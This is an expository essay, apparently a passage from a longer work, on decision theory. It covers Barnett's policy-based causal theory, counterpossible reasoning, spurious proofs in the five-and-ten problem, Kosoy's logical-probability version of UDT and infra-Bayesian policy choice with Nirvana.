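Here π_D,a means being the kind of agent who takes a in D. POLICY is the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For a computer program, it is the original source code. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from POLICY to both the act and the prediction, so the agent one-boxes.

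Despite its name, the theory ranks options that are closer to single outputs than to UDT 1.1 policies, because Barnett treats two policies as the same if they prescribe the same choice in the problem at hand. If the number a copy sees is part of the problem, the agent in Dai's two-copy game still has to work out separately what the other copy will do.

Barnett needs these coarse policies to deal with an objection. Suppose a year at a gym is worth $550 to you and costs $600, or $500 if you registered last year. You can't remember whether you registered, but you think the probability that you did is p. The best complete policy is to register and then join, which earns you $50. But if you didn't register, joining loses you $50. Barnett's agent ranks only what she does now, so she values joining at 100p − 50 dollars and joins only if p is at least 1/2.

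Choosing POLICY also doesn't settle whether the agent should update. In Barnett's version of the mugging, the agent loses $5 or wins $1,000,000. She refuses to pay if she updates on the coin toss, but if she doesn't update, she pays, because that policy has an expected value of $499,997.50. Barnett wants her to pay, and so adds a rule that she should ignore anything she observes between forming her policy and acting. This rule weakens Barnett's criticism that Meacham relies on initial probabilities when an agent's current ones would do.

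### Is the policy really a cause?

Barnett's agent one-boxes after the prediction because she treats her original source code as something she is choosing now. The arrows out of POLICY are causal, but deliberating now doesn't cause code that already exists.

This matters in a blackmail case from Soares and Fallenstein. A researcher obtains an AI's source code and considers releasing a virus that would cost the AI $150 unless it paid him $100. He will release it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. Before he decides, the AI can modify itself to always refuse to pay. If it thinks that the probability r of an attack doesn't depend on its choice, modifying itself has an expected cost of $150r and doing nothing has an expected cost of $100r, so an ordinary CDT agent does nothing. Soares and Fallenstein thought a causal agent who chose policies would do the same.

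Barnett replies that such an agent would modify itself. He argues that if the AI's original code determines what it will decide, the AI can't coherently imagine deciding differently while the code stays the same. I think this reply gives up much of what distinguishes the theory from FDT, since a causal decision theorist will say that the AI can't influence its original code, just as it can't influence an old prediction.

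Barnett's theory and FDT still differ about copies. Suppose a professor writes a decision algorithm on a whiteboard and two students each build an agent that runs it. The writing is a common cause of what both agents do, so Barnett's agents cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose instead that the professor only tells the students to use their favourite decision theory, and they happen to write the same algorithm. Each agent then has its own POLICY, which has no effect on the other's, so Barnett's agents defect. FDT agents who know that they run the same algorithm cooperate in both cases.

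| Problem | Causal, policy chosen before the prediction | Causal, policy chosen after it | Evidential, valued by the prior | Logical, valued by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one-box | two-box | one-box | one-box |
| Counterfactual mugging | pay | refuse | pay | pay |
| Dilemma between independently written copies | defect | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| XOR blackmail | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
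| Smoking lesion, without the tickle defence | smoke | smoke | abstain | smoke |

The two causal columns use ordinary CDT, without Barnett's claim that the agent can choose her original source code. In the dilemma, neither program causally influences the other, so choosing early doesn't help.

An evidential agent who evaluates policies using her prior doesn't pay in XOR blackmail, because her policy for the letter is no evidence about termites until the letter arrives. Using the prior doesn't solve the smoking lesion problem, where being the kind of person who smokes is still evidence of having the lesion. Barnett rejects evidential policy choice for this reason. Using logical dependence gives the intended answer in every row of the table, but only if the agent can work out what depends on her algorithm.

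### Commitment or rational choice?

An agent who pays Omega can be seen as cooperating with her past self, and this idea can be extended to FDT and UDT as a whole. On this view, the two theories describe which commitments an earlier self should make, while decision theory describes what to do if no commitment binds you. This view explains why one-boxers do well without claiming that anyone can affect a prediction that has already been made.

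Schwarz's argument in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* supports this view. He argues that an agent directly controls only her present act and should treat her future acts like those of another person. Even the best available plan may be useless to her, because she can't make her later self follow it.

In an example from Derek Parfit, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so threats no longer work on him and the robber has less reason to fear that the man will write down the number of the getaway car. Parfit thought that taking the drug was rational but that what the man did under its influence was not. Barnett replies that those acts are rational because they belong to the best policy. Even if the man survived without the drug, Barnett thinks he should let the robber drive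 away without noting the number. A causal decision theorist would note it, because the robber can no longer punish him.

Barnett also denies that policy-based theories change the subject, since they still tell an agent which act to choose and differ from CDT only in how she evaluates it. The commitment view also leaves open whether honouring a commitment is rational. An agent who is physically forced to pay has nothing left to decide, but otherwise she still has to choose whether to honour her commitment. McClennen would say that honouring it can be rational, while Schwarz's argument suggests that an earlier plan isn't enough to make it rational.

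Defenders of the commitment view can say that an agent should make a general commitment now to do whatever she would have wanted to commit to in advance, so that it covers games she has never heard of. But if she commits at noon, she has no causal reason to include predictions based on a scan from that morning in her commitment. An FDT agent one-boxes against those predictors too, so the commitment view can't justify all of FDT's answers on causal grounds.

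## How can an agent reason about an output it will not give?

An agent who chooses by logical dependence compares several outputs of her algorithm, but a fixed algorithm returns only one output for each input. If hers returns "one-box", then "my algorithm returns 'two-box'" is false in the same way as 2 + 2 = 5. A supposition like this, which contradicts logic as well as the facts, is called a *counterpossible*.

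Some counterpossibles seem easy to reason about. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give the example of P = NP, the claim that if a computer can check solutions to a problem quickly, it can also find them quickly. The statement "if P = NP, much of the internet's encryption would fail" would still seem right even after someone proved that P and NP are different.

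Classical logic, however, gives no reason to prefer that conclusion to any other. Suppose we accept both "the algorithm returns 5" and "the algorithm doesn't return 5". The first implies that either the algorithm returns 5 or the moon is cheese. The second rules out the first option, so the moon is cheese. Logicians call this the principle of explosion. The ordinary logical "if" causes a similar problem. "If p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so it is true whenever p is that the algorithm gives an output it won't give. If the algorithm won't return "two-box", then "if it returns 'two-box', the agent gets a million dollars" and "if it returns 'two-box', the agent gets nothing" are both true.

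An agent that reasons with probabilities has the same problem. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency* that a standard Bayesian agent gives probability 1 to every logical truth, so if she knows her source code, she knows her output. She gives every other output probability 0, and any probability conditional on one of them is 0/0, which is undefined. A real agent hasn't worked out everything that follows from her code, which leaves her some room to consider alternatives, but she can still go wrong if she proves the wrong things about herself.

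### Choosing by searching for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein describe an algorithm that uses the ordinary "if" anyway. The environment is a program E() that contains the agent's program A() and returns an outcome. The algorithm looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can express facts about programs.

1. It starts with the best possible outcome.
2. For each action a, it checks whether Peano arithmetic proves "if A() = a, then E() = this outcome".
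3. If there is a proof, it returns a.
4. If no action has a proof, it moves on to the next-best outcome. If it runs out of outcomes, it returns the first action on its list.

In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The agent first searches for a proof that cooperating or defecting gives 3. It finds none, because cooperating gives 2 and defecting gives 1. It then searches for a proof that either action gives 2, finds one for cooperating, and returns "cooperate".

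The algorithm can also choose between policies. In their longer report, Soares and Fallenstein apply it to an AI whose source code a blackmailer has obtained. The outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0 if the blackmailer leaves the AI alone, −100 if the AI pays and −150 if he attacks. Under the policy "pay", he blackmails the AI, so there is no proof that this policy gives 0. Under "refuse", he can tell from the code that the AI would refuse, so he leaves it alone. The algorithm finds a proof that "refuse" gives 0 and returns that policy.

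This method is attractive because nobody has to tell the agent where her copies are. A proof can establish that another program computes the same function, even if it is written in a different programming language. But checking whether a proof exists requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever stop. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best choice and don't expect anyone to run the algorithm. A bigger limitation is that the algorithm needs a proof of exactly what will happen. Such a proof may not exist if the outcome depends on chance, or if other agents are searching for proofs about this agent.

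An agent's skill at proving things can also put it at a disadvantage. In a game that Slepnev described in 2011, a human and a proof-searching agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The human knows that the agent can simulate him, so he writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1. The human gets $9 and the agent gets $1 because the human is hard to influence, even though the agent understands him much better than he understands it.

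### When the algorithm evaluates something else

Soares and Fallenstein also show that the algorithm can fail when it evaluates another program. Suppose High, Med and Low give outcomes of 3, 2 and 1, and A() is a program that always returns Low. Peano arithmetic easily proves that A() doesn't return Med, and so, by the principle of explosion, it also proves "if A() = Med, then E() = 3". If the search considers Med before High, it picks Med as the best action.

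This doesn't happen when A() is the proof-searching algorithm itself. Suppose Peano arithmetic could prove that A() doesn't return some action a. It would then also prove that a leads to the best outcome. The search would find this proof and return a, unless it had already found a proof that another action leads to the best outcome. Returning a would make the original theorem false, which is impossible if Peano arithmetic proves only truths. So the algorithm gets the best outcome that it can prove some action leads to.

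This works because a misleading proof that an unchosen action is very good would cause the algorithm to choose that action, so the proof can't exist. This reasoning doesn't settle what happens when a misleading proof makes an action look bad. Soares and Fallenstein are also troubled that the method fails for the program that always returns Low. They ask how complex a procedure must be before we can sensibly ask what would happen if it chose something else, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count.

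### The five-and-ten problem

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and she cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant give the following programs for the agent and her universe. U() returns 5 if A() returns 5, and 10 if A() returns 10. A() spends a long time searching for a proof of a statement of this form:

"If A() = 5, then U() = x, and if A() = 10, then U() = y"

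The agent returns 5 if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and otherwise returns 10. We would expect it to find no such proof and return 10.

If A() searches for long enough, it returns 5. The explanation uses Löb's theorem (Martin Löb, 1955), by which a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the statement "if A() = 5, then U() = 5, and if A() = 10, then U() = 0".

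1. Suppose P is provable.
2. A() will find a proof of P if it searches for long enough. Since 5 is greater than 0, it will return 5.
3. U() will then return 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. A() doesn't return 10, so the second half of P is true as well, because an "if" statement with a false first part is always true.
5. P is therefore true if it is provable.
6. Steps 1 to 5 only require inspecting the two programs, so the formal system can carry them out itself. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove P.
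7. A() finds the proof and returns 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. The proof has no mistake in it, and P is true. But "if A() = 10, then U() = 0" is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10, and she doesn't take it because she has proved P. More thought wouldn't help, because she found the proof by thinking for long enough.

A person can have equally absurd thoughts and still choose well. Someone who knows that she will take the $10 might think, "I'd have to be blind to take the $5." Taking the $5 still looks bad, so she takes the $10. The formal agent can instead take the $5 because it expects something absurd to happen if it takes the $10.

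The programs are slightly biased, since finding a proof can only lead them to take the $5, and they take the $10 only by default. Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm doesn't have this flaw. It first looks for an action that it can prove gives 10. It could prove that taking the $5 gives 10 only by proving that it won't take the $5. It would then take the $5, which is a contradiction. But it can prove that taking the $10 gives 10, so it takes the $10. The algorithm relies on an oracle that can check every possible proof.

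An agent without an oracle could look for proofs about both bills, starting with the shortest, and take the bill with the higher proven payoff. In the simple universe above, she takes the $10 because the non-spurious proofs are very short. But if somebody replaces the universe with an equivalent program that is harder to analyse, those proofs become longer while the spurious one stays about the same length, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

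### A valid proof from a bad adviser

Benja Fallenstein first pointed out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, 2012) then constructed an agent that acts on one. Another program, Q, supplies this agent with a proof. If the proof is valid and shows that some action gives a utility of u while every other action gives at most u, the agent takes that action. Action 1 gives a utility of 5, and any other action gives 10.

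Q searches only for a proof that action 1 gives 5 and that anything else gives at most 5. If it finds one, the agent takes action 1, which makes the statement true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so Q finds it and the agent gets 5 when it could have had 10. Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Q is dangerous because it ignores the genuine proofs and accepts only the spurious one.

A search that starts with the actions that seem likely to have short proofs could do the same thing by accident, without anyone designing Q maliciously. cousin_it noted that if the branch where the agent doesn't take action 1 includes a long calculation, the genuine proof has to work through it, but the spurious proof can skip it. If that branch returned 0 instead of 10, the agent might make the right choice for a spurious reason. So an agent can't safely rely on every source of valid proofs.

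### Would uncertainty help?

A natural response is that no real agent is certain of what she will do, if only because her hardware might malfunction. Demski and Garrabrant answer that an agent who is 95% sure that she faces the five-and-ten problem can still go wrong within that 95%. Uncertainty also lets an agent condition on an unlikely action, but it doesn't make the results sensible. Suppose an agent almost always goes left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged her circuits. When she considers going right, she imagines being insane and the harm that would follow. If she goes left for that reason, she is comparing going left with working circuits to going right with damaged ones, when she should compare both actions with working circuits.

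Someone might instead give the agent a random variable that occasionally changes her action, and evaluate her options by conditioning on it. In the discussion of his post, cousin_it asked how many copies of this variable there would be in Newcomb's problem. If the agent and the predictor's model of her share one variable, then whoever set up the problem has already told her where that model is. If they have separate variables, she learns nothing about the prediction by conditioning on hers.

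An agent could also learn by occasionally trying each action at moments she can't predict. Demski and Garrabrant describe why this can mislead her. Suppose she is applying for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can tell what kind of person she is. A rare, random theft wouldn't show up in the interview, or the interviewer might excuse it as a one-off. The agent could therefore learn that stealing is profitable, although nobody would hire a guard who regularly stole. The same would happen in repeated rounds of Newcomb's problem if the predictor couldn't foresee random choices. An agent who normally takes one box would usually find the million when she randomly took both, so she would learn that two-boxing pays $1,000 more. If she regularly took both, she would usually get only $1,000.

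### Surgery or conditioning?

Soares and Dai agree that an agent should ask what follows if her algorithm returns a given output, but they disagree about how to work this out. Soares prefers to set the output in a graph, much as a CDT agent sets an act. This avoids dividing by zero, because the agent can set a node to a value she knows it doesn't have. It also avoids logical explosion, as long as the graph leaves out why the algorithm returns what it does.

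However, someone has to draw the graph. Soares and Fallenstein list several things they don't know how to do:

- Find the algorithms in a description of the world that mentions only molecules or transistors.
- Recognise that two programs compute the same function when somebody has disguised one of them.
- Represent an opponent who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. They can draw this graph by hand, with one arrow from the agent's algorithm and another from a source of randomness, but they have no method for producing it.
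- Work out how changing one algorithm's output affects algorithms that resemble it without referring to it.

Dai prefers to use conditional probabilities. He explained that an agent who conditions on "I make this decision" needs to know what "I" refers to. Dai thought that treating "I" as a basic ingredient of the world led to many problems, so he replaced the statement with a logical one, "source code X outputs Y". To condition on that, the agent needs a probability distribution in which X's output is still uncertain.

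Dai's approach needs no graph, but he didn't specify the probability distribution. He also didn't explain what the agent should do once she has worked out her output and the alternatives have probability zero. Soares and Fallenstein warn that even while she is still uncertain, conditioning may bring back EDT's difficulties, because an unlikely output can be evidence of whatever would have produced it.

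Their disagreement therefore resembles the one between CDT and EDT, but concerns algorithms instead of acts. Suppose an agent gets $100 for returning A and nothing for returning B, and loses $1,000 if the millionth digit of pi is even. Her programmer also used the digit when writing her code. Before she calculates anything, she thinks she is 90% likely to return A if the digit is even and 10% likely if it is odd.

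| Output | Value if she conditions on it | Value if she sets it in a graph |
|---|---|---|
| A | −$800 | −$400 |
| B | −$100 | −$500 |

If she conditions on her output, she returns B because it is good news about pi. If her graph has an arrow from the digit to her algorithm, she cuts that arrow and returns A for the extra $100. The example has the same weakness as the smoking lesion, since an agent who follows either rule would have reason to doubt the 90% and 10%. I still think returning A is right, but the graph is hard to justify. With physical causes, we can often use timing or experiments to decide which way an arrow points, but a digit of pi has no date, and nobody can change it to see what else changes.

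Demski and Garrabrant suggest that we can easily give the right answers to particular problems largely because, when we write a problem down, we leave a gap where the agent goes and imagine putting different agents into it. An agent inside the problem has to find that gap herself. They also consider that there may be no correct answers about what she "would" get from another output, but reply that intelligent agents do manage to make decisions, and we still need to explain how.

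### Stopping before the contradiction

*Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, which Vanessa Kosoy posted on LessWrong on 21 February 2014 under the name Squark, fills in much of what Dai left open. Kosoy is an AI researcher who later developed what she calls infra-Bayesian methods. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Squark claims authorship of "Forecasting using incomplete models", a paper by Kosoy.

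She starts with a formal system F and tosses a fair coin for every statement in it to decide whether to label it true or false. Each statement therefore has an initial probability of 1/2, which she writes as P₀(s) = 1/2. She then chooses a number D, the "depth of analysis", and rejects every set of labels that contains a contradiction of length D or less. The new probability of a statement is

P_D(s) = P₀(s | there are no contradictions of length D or less)

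This is the share of the surviving sets of labels in which s is true. Kosoy found that Fallenstein had already proposed essentially the same way of assigning probabilities.

For example, take the three statements "A produces 1", "U is 3/4" and "if A produces 1, then U is 3/4". There are eight ways to label them. Suppose D is large enough to include a proof of the third statement. Only three ways survive:

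| A produces 1 | U is 3/4 | If A produces 1, then U is 3/4 |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

"A produces 1" has probability 1/3, so it is still possible. Conditioning on it leaves only the first row, so "U is 3/4" then has probability 1.

As D grows, the probability of any statement that F can prove eventually reaches 1, and the probability of any statement it can refute eventually reaches 0. Statements longer than D stay at 1/2. Kosoy calculates the expected value of a number between 0 and 1, written E_D, by taking its binary digits and adding up their place values, each weighted by the probability that the digit is 1.

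Now let A be a decision algorithm, U its utility and c a possible output. The value of c is

V(c, A; U) = E_D(U | "A produces c"), where D = D(c, A)

D(c, A) is the greatest depth at which "A produces c" still has a probability above zero. We reason about what follows from c up to this depth, stopping just before we can prove that A won't produce it. If A does produce c and F is consistent, we never reach a contradiction, so Kosoy takes the limit as D goes to infinity.

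### Two outputs and two payoffs

In reply to a comment, Kosoy gives the example of an algorithm that gets u₀ if it returns 0 and u₁ if it returns 1. Suppose u₀ is 1/4 and u₁ is 3/4, but the algorithm returns 0. Suppose also that F can prove "if A() = 1, then U = 3/4" by a depth of 1,000, but needs a depth of 1,000,000 to prove that A() isn't 1. The value of returning 1 then changes as follows.

1. At a very small depth, nothing connects the output to U. Each binary digit of U is a coin toss, so U has an expected value of 1/2.
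2. From a depth of 1,000, every surviving set of labels that includes "A() = 1" also makes U equal to 3/4.
3. At a depth of 999,999, "A() = 1" is still possible, and U is still 3/4 if we condition on it.
4. At a depth of 1,000,000, "A() = 1" has probability zero. Kosoy uses the depth just before this, so returning 1 is worth 3/4.

Returning 0 is worth 1/4, so the algorithm has chosen the worse output. According to Kosoy, the definition also gives the natural values in a simple model of Newcomb's problem, where computing the payoff from the output is much easier than computing the output itself. If u₀ and u₁ have long binary expansions, the values are only approximate, and their accuracy depends on how hard the output is to determine.

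The definition depends on an output's consequences being easier to prove than the output itself. For the program that always returns Low, a very short proof refutes "A() = High". The calculation might therefore have to stop before it reached any conclusion about High's consequences, which would leave High worth about 1/2. That is better than explosion, which makes an impossible action look like the best one. If the legitimate proof about an output is very long, as in cousin_it's variation, the calculation could still find a spurious proof of a misleading conditional first, and that conditional could determine the output's value.

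Kosoy had tried something similar in an earlier post, *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*. She considered a program that predicts utility within a time limit T, and asked how much its estimate would rise if it were given the agent's output. The information adds nothing if T is too short for the program to use it, or long enough for the program to compute the output itself. She therefore chose the T at which the information raised the estimate most. By 2014, she found her earlier use of UDT unsatisfactory.

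### Using policies as outputs

Kosoy lets c belong to any set C. If C is a set of acts or strings, her definition values single outputs, as in UDT 1.0. If C is a set of policies, it becomes

π* = argmax over π of V(π, A; U)

and the agent then does π*(x) when she observes x. This is a form of UDT 1.1, since she ranks policies, doesn't condition on x and uses the logical consequences of her algorithm's output. That is an inference from the definition, not a claim Kosoy makes in the post.

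In Dai's two-copy game, a short proof establishes the payoff of each of the four policies, so the definition ranks the two winning policies above the others. If C contains only the outputs A and B, and F has no short proof that connects the copies' answers, both outputs get about the same value.

Choosing policies this way wouldn't make the agent updateless about mathematics. Suppose Omega uses a digit of pi as its coin, and the agent can work out the digit more easily than her policy. If the digit goes against her, she refuses to pay, as does a UDT 1.0 agent who can calculate the digit.

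### Limits of the definition

Kosoy calls her version of UDT "non-constructive" because it assigns values to outputs but isn't an algorithm for choosing one. Turning it into such an algorithm would be hard. To find D(c, A), an agent would have to discover when it could first prove that it won't return c, which would mean predicting its decision before making it.

Commenters also doubted whether the probabilities converge as D grows. One considered a statement X that F can neither prove nor refute. Suppose X has probability 1/2, and we then exclude the combination "Y", "if Y then X" and "not X", where Y is a new statement. This removes a quarter of the cases in which X is false, so the probability of X rises to 4/7. There are infinitely many new statements to use as Y, so the commenter thought the probability might never converge. Somebody replied that if nothing in F favours X over "not X",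 equal shifts in the other direction should cancel these out, but the discussion didn't settle the matter.

This problem is less serious for the values than for the probabilities. Kosoy notes in the post that the expected value of U converges if F can decide every binary digit of U. The definition also doesn't need a limit for outputs that F can rule out, because the calculation stops at a finite depth.

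Kosoy's use of the definition creates a different limit. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had defined an agent's intelligence as its expected performance across computable environments, but their agent stands outside its environment. Kosoy wanted a measure of intelligence for agents that are part of the physical world. She suggests thinking of this measure as the value of a programmer's decision about what to put into a robot.

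The measure starts with an "innate model" N of the universe and of the machine that runs the agent. A hypothesis H about the universe gets the weight

2^(−L(H)) · (1 − e^(−t(H)/t))

L(H) is the length of the hypothesis in bits, t(H) is how long it agrees with N, and t is how long we expect N to hold. If t is 10 steps, the second factor is about 0.63 for a hypothesis that agrees with N for 10 steps and about 0.10 for one that agrees for a single step. The agent therefore begins with probabilities that favour N, as if she had seen evidence for it. This is why Kosoy describes the framework as "partially updated" and suggests keeping this updating to a minimum.

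This affects counterfactual mugging. Kosoy thinks that, leaving aside the computation required, the best agent by her measure handles the usual version well. But it doesn't handle the problem well if the agent wouldn't exist had the coin landed the other way, because N, which also defines what the utility function is about, assumes that the agent exists.

### The revision of March 2014

On 8 March 2014, Kosoy published a new version that uses two universes. One is an ideal universe that obeys N, in which nothing can damage the agent's machine. The other is the physical universe, where utility is calculated and N imposes no restrictions. Only logical probabilities connect the program that the ideal universe produces to whatever versions of the agent exist in the physical one.

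Kosoy could now drop t and use a prior over physical universes that she hadn't updated in favour of N. She considered this truly updateless. The change was also meant to help in muggings where the agent doesn't exist in the other world. It removed a danger in the old version, where an agent that discovered even a small early violation of N would lose all reason to trust its own mind. However, the agent's utility function now has to cover every possible universe, including those that look nothing like the one its designer had in mind. Kosoy sketched a way to extend a utility function from one kind of universe to all the others.

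The revision also changed how the agent reasons about an output it won't give. Kosoy replaced coin tosses and a maximum depth with randomly generated proofs. To estimate a binary digit of the utility, the new method generates random strings until one encodes a proof that the output makes the digit 1 or a proof that the output makes the digit 0. The probability that the digit is 1 is the chance that this final string proves it is 1.

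Short proofs are much more likely to appear than long ones, so the calculation no longer has to stop before it reaches a contradiction. If the genuine proof is 100 bits long and the shortest spurious one is 200 bits long, the genuine one is 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely to appear. But if a long calculation makes the genuine proof longer than the spurious one, the spurious one is more likely to appear.

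## How did Kosoy and Appel formalise policy choice?

Since 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have been developing *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning and choice in which an agent ranks whole policies by what each one guarantees her. Kosoy's 2014 definition required the agent to reason about outputs that her algorithm wouldn't return, whereas in infra-Bayesianism she considers a set of ordinary environments. In some of these, a predictor predicts her behaviour incorrectly, and an artificial reward stops those environments from affecting her choice.

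The theory began with a problem in Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability to everything that might happen, and the usual guarantees hold only if the true hypothesis is on the list. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, note that this approach works only when the agent is more expressive than her environment. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy is on a list H. A strategy that does well against everything on H may not be on H itself. If so, at least one of them faces an opponent she or he hasn't considered. A predictor who models the agent creates the same difficulty, because a complete description of the predictor would have to include a description of the agent.

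### Hypotheses that leave things out

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be incomplete. In the simplest case, it is a *credal set*, which is a closed and convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members. The hypothesis is that the true distribution is in the set, but it doesn't specify which member it is. The philosopher Isaac Levi introduced the term "credal set" long before infra-Bayesianism.

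The agent values each option by the worst distribution in its set. In the notation of Kosoy and Pathak, where x is an option, y an outcome, r the reward and h(x) the credal set that hypothesis h assigns to x, the best value she can guarantee is

V = max over x of min over P in h(x) of E_P[r(x, y)]

Suppose an agent watches a sequence of 0s and 1s. A fair coin produces every second digit, and a stranger chooses the others. Before each digit, the agent may bet that it will be 1, winning $3 if she is right and losing $1 if she is wrong. The bet has an expected value of 0.5 × $3 − 0.5 × $1 = $1 on the coin's digits, so she takes it. If her hypothesis puts no limits on what the stranger does, she declines to bet on his digits, because in the worst case he chooses 0 and she loses $1.

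A second hypothesis might be that the stranger picks 1 at least 60% of the time, which makes the worst case 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 = $1.40. The agent can have an ordinary prior over the two hypotheses, and she averages their worst cases. If she gives each a probability of 1/2, betting on the stranger is worth ½ × 1.40 − ½ × 1 = $0.20, so she tries it. Appel expects such an agent to bet occasionally and give up if she keeps losing.

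This answers part of a common objection to worst-case reasoning. A reader told Kosoy that he might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but he doesn't choose policies by how well they would do if that happened. Kosoy replied that one of the agent's hypotheses can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and the agent can learn this hypothesis and plan accordingly. The agent assumes the worst only about what it can't learn.

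### Belief functions and Nirvana

A *belief function* Θ assigns a set of probability distributions to each policy. The distributions are over histories, which are sequences of actions and observations. With U for utility, the agent follows

π* = argmax over π of min over P in Θ(π) of E_P[U]

An ordinary environment is a special case in which each policy gets a single distribution and what happens next depends only on what has happened so far. Newcomb's problem isn't an ordinary environment, because the content of box B depends on what the agent is going to do. Appel's method turns such a problem into a set of ordinary environments.

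1. For each policy the agent could have, write an environment in which the predictor has predicted that policy.
2. Add a rule that if the agent ever departs from the predicted policy, the history ends in "Nirvana", a special observation that brings infinite reward.
3. Value each of the agent's policies by its worst result across all these environments.

Appel uses the name Murphy for the imagined adversary who picks the environment. Murphy wants the agent to do badly, so whenever he can, he avoids environments in which she might reach Nirvana. That leaves the one that predicts her correctly.

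With a perfect predictor, Newcomb's problem becomes:

| | Predictor expected one-boxing, so box B is full | Predictor expected two-boxing, so box B is empty | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent one-boxes. Without Nirvana, the two missing entries would be $0 for one-boxing with an empty box and $1,001,000 for two-boxing with a full one. The worst case would then be $0 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, so the agent would two-box.

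The method also works for a predictor who is right 99% of the time. The first environment fills box B with probability 99% and the second with probability 1%, and any departure from the policy written into an environment still leads to Nirvana. The worst-case expected payoffs are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same values that an FDT agent calculates.

Appel presents the method as an attempt to replicate UDT and has said that the basic results capture most of it. In AXRP (2021), an interview podcast, Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism solves the problems that led people to invent updateless and functional decision theory, neither of which they had fully formalised. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she described its behaviour in Newcomb-like problems as more or less equivalent to FDT's. Of the numbered versions of UDT, it most resembles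 UDT 1.1, because the argmax is over whole policies π and the agent compares them without first conditioning on an observation.

Dai's two-copy game, in which the copies see different numbers and win $10 each by giving different answers, shows the resemblance. There are four possible policies and therefore four environments, each of which hard-codes one policy for the other copy. Suppose the agent thinks she is equally likely to see "1" or "2". If her policy is A on "1" and B on "2", every environment with a different policy has at least an even chance of ending in Nirvana, so Murphy has to choose the matching environment, where she gets $10. The policy of always answering A gets $0 in its matching environment. She still needs a fixed rule for choosing between the two winning policies, as a UDT 1.1 agent does.

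### Is the infinite reward a cheat?

One critic objected that Nirvana is an artificial intervention. On this view, the modeller adds the cases in which the predictor is wrong, gives them infinite value so that the agent will ignore them, and then concludes that the agent one-boxes. The critic argued that this result only reflects the modeller's assumptions, and that it would be simpler to cross out those cases by hand.

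Kosoy answered that the infinite reward isn't essential. The theory can instead use losses and allow the probabilities to add up to less than 1. Histories in which the predictor is wrong then get a probability of zero, so Murphy can't raise the expected loss by choosing them. If the agent's loss in Newcomb's problem is the amount by which she falls short of $1,001,000, her worst loss is $1,000 from one-boxing and $1,000,000 from two-boxing.

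This version removes infinity, but someone still has to specify which histories have probability zero. The critic seems to be right about a single problem, because whoever writes the environments has already decided which predictions go with which policies. FDT's graphs have the same limitation.

Kosoy's main reply was that the critic was looking at the wrong kind of problem. Discussions of CDT and EDT usually assume that the agent already knows how the world works, in the form her theory needs. Kosoy thinks we should ask what an agent can learn. The simplest way is to repeat the problem and see whether she ends up with the best available payoff.

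In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Kosoy says that virtually any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm learns to one-box in a repeated Newcomb's problem, because the agent finds the million after one-boxing but not after two-boxing. The agent learns to treat the link between its act and the prediction as if it were causal. This assumes that the predictor also foresees the agent's experiments, unlike the predictor in Demski and Garrabrant's example.

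Ordinary reinforcement learning, however, fails in a repeated counterfactual mugging. A learner who pays loses $100 whenever the coin lands heads. On tails she takes no action and either receives the $10,000 or doesn't, so nothing in those rounds connects the prize with paying. Kosoy says that reinforcement learning also fails in repeated XOR blackmail. She claims that an infra-Bayesian learner provably approaches the best payoff in such problems if they satisfy a condition called pseudocausality.

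*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents what it calls the first proof-of-concept agent of this kind. The agent handles problems with finitely many outcomes in which nothing carries over from one round to the next. The paper reports that the agent chooses the best strategy in Newcomb's problem and does better in the worst case than a Bayesian agent when some probabilities are unknown. This shows that an agent can carry out the calculations, at least in very small problems.

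### An update that keeps the other branch

A UDT agent still pays Omega after seeing heads because it doesn't update. Infra-Bayesian agents do update, but by a rule that preserves their original ranking of policies.

To apply the rule, the agent needs more than a set of probability distributions. Aryal and colleagues define an *a-measure*, short for "affine measure", as a pair (λμ, b). Here μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a weight and b is a fixed amount called the offset. The value of the pair is

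λ · E_μ[U] + b

Each environment starts with a weight of 1 and an offset of 0. When the agent makes an observation, she does the following for every environment.

1. She keeps the histories that fit the observation, with the probabilities they already had.
2. She works out how much the other histories contributed to the expected utility and adds that amount to b.
3. She shifts and rescales all the results in the same way, so that a constant utility of 0 is worth 0 and a constant utility of 1 is worth 1. This doesn't affect which option is best.

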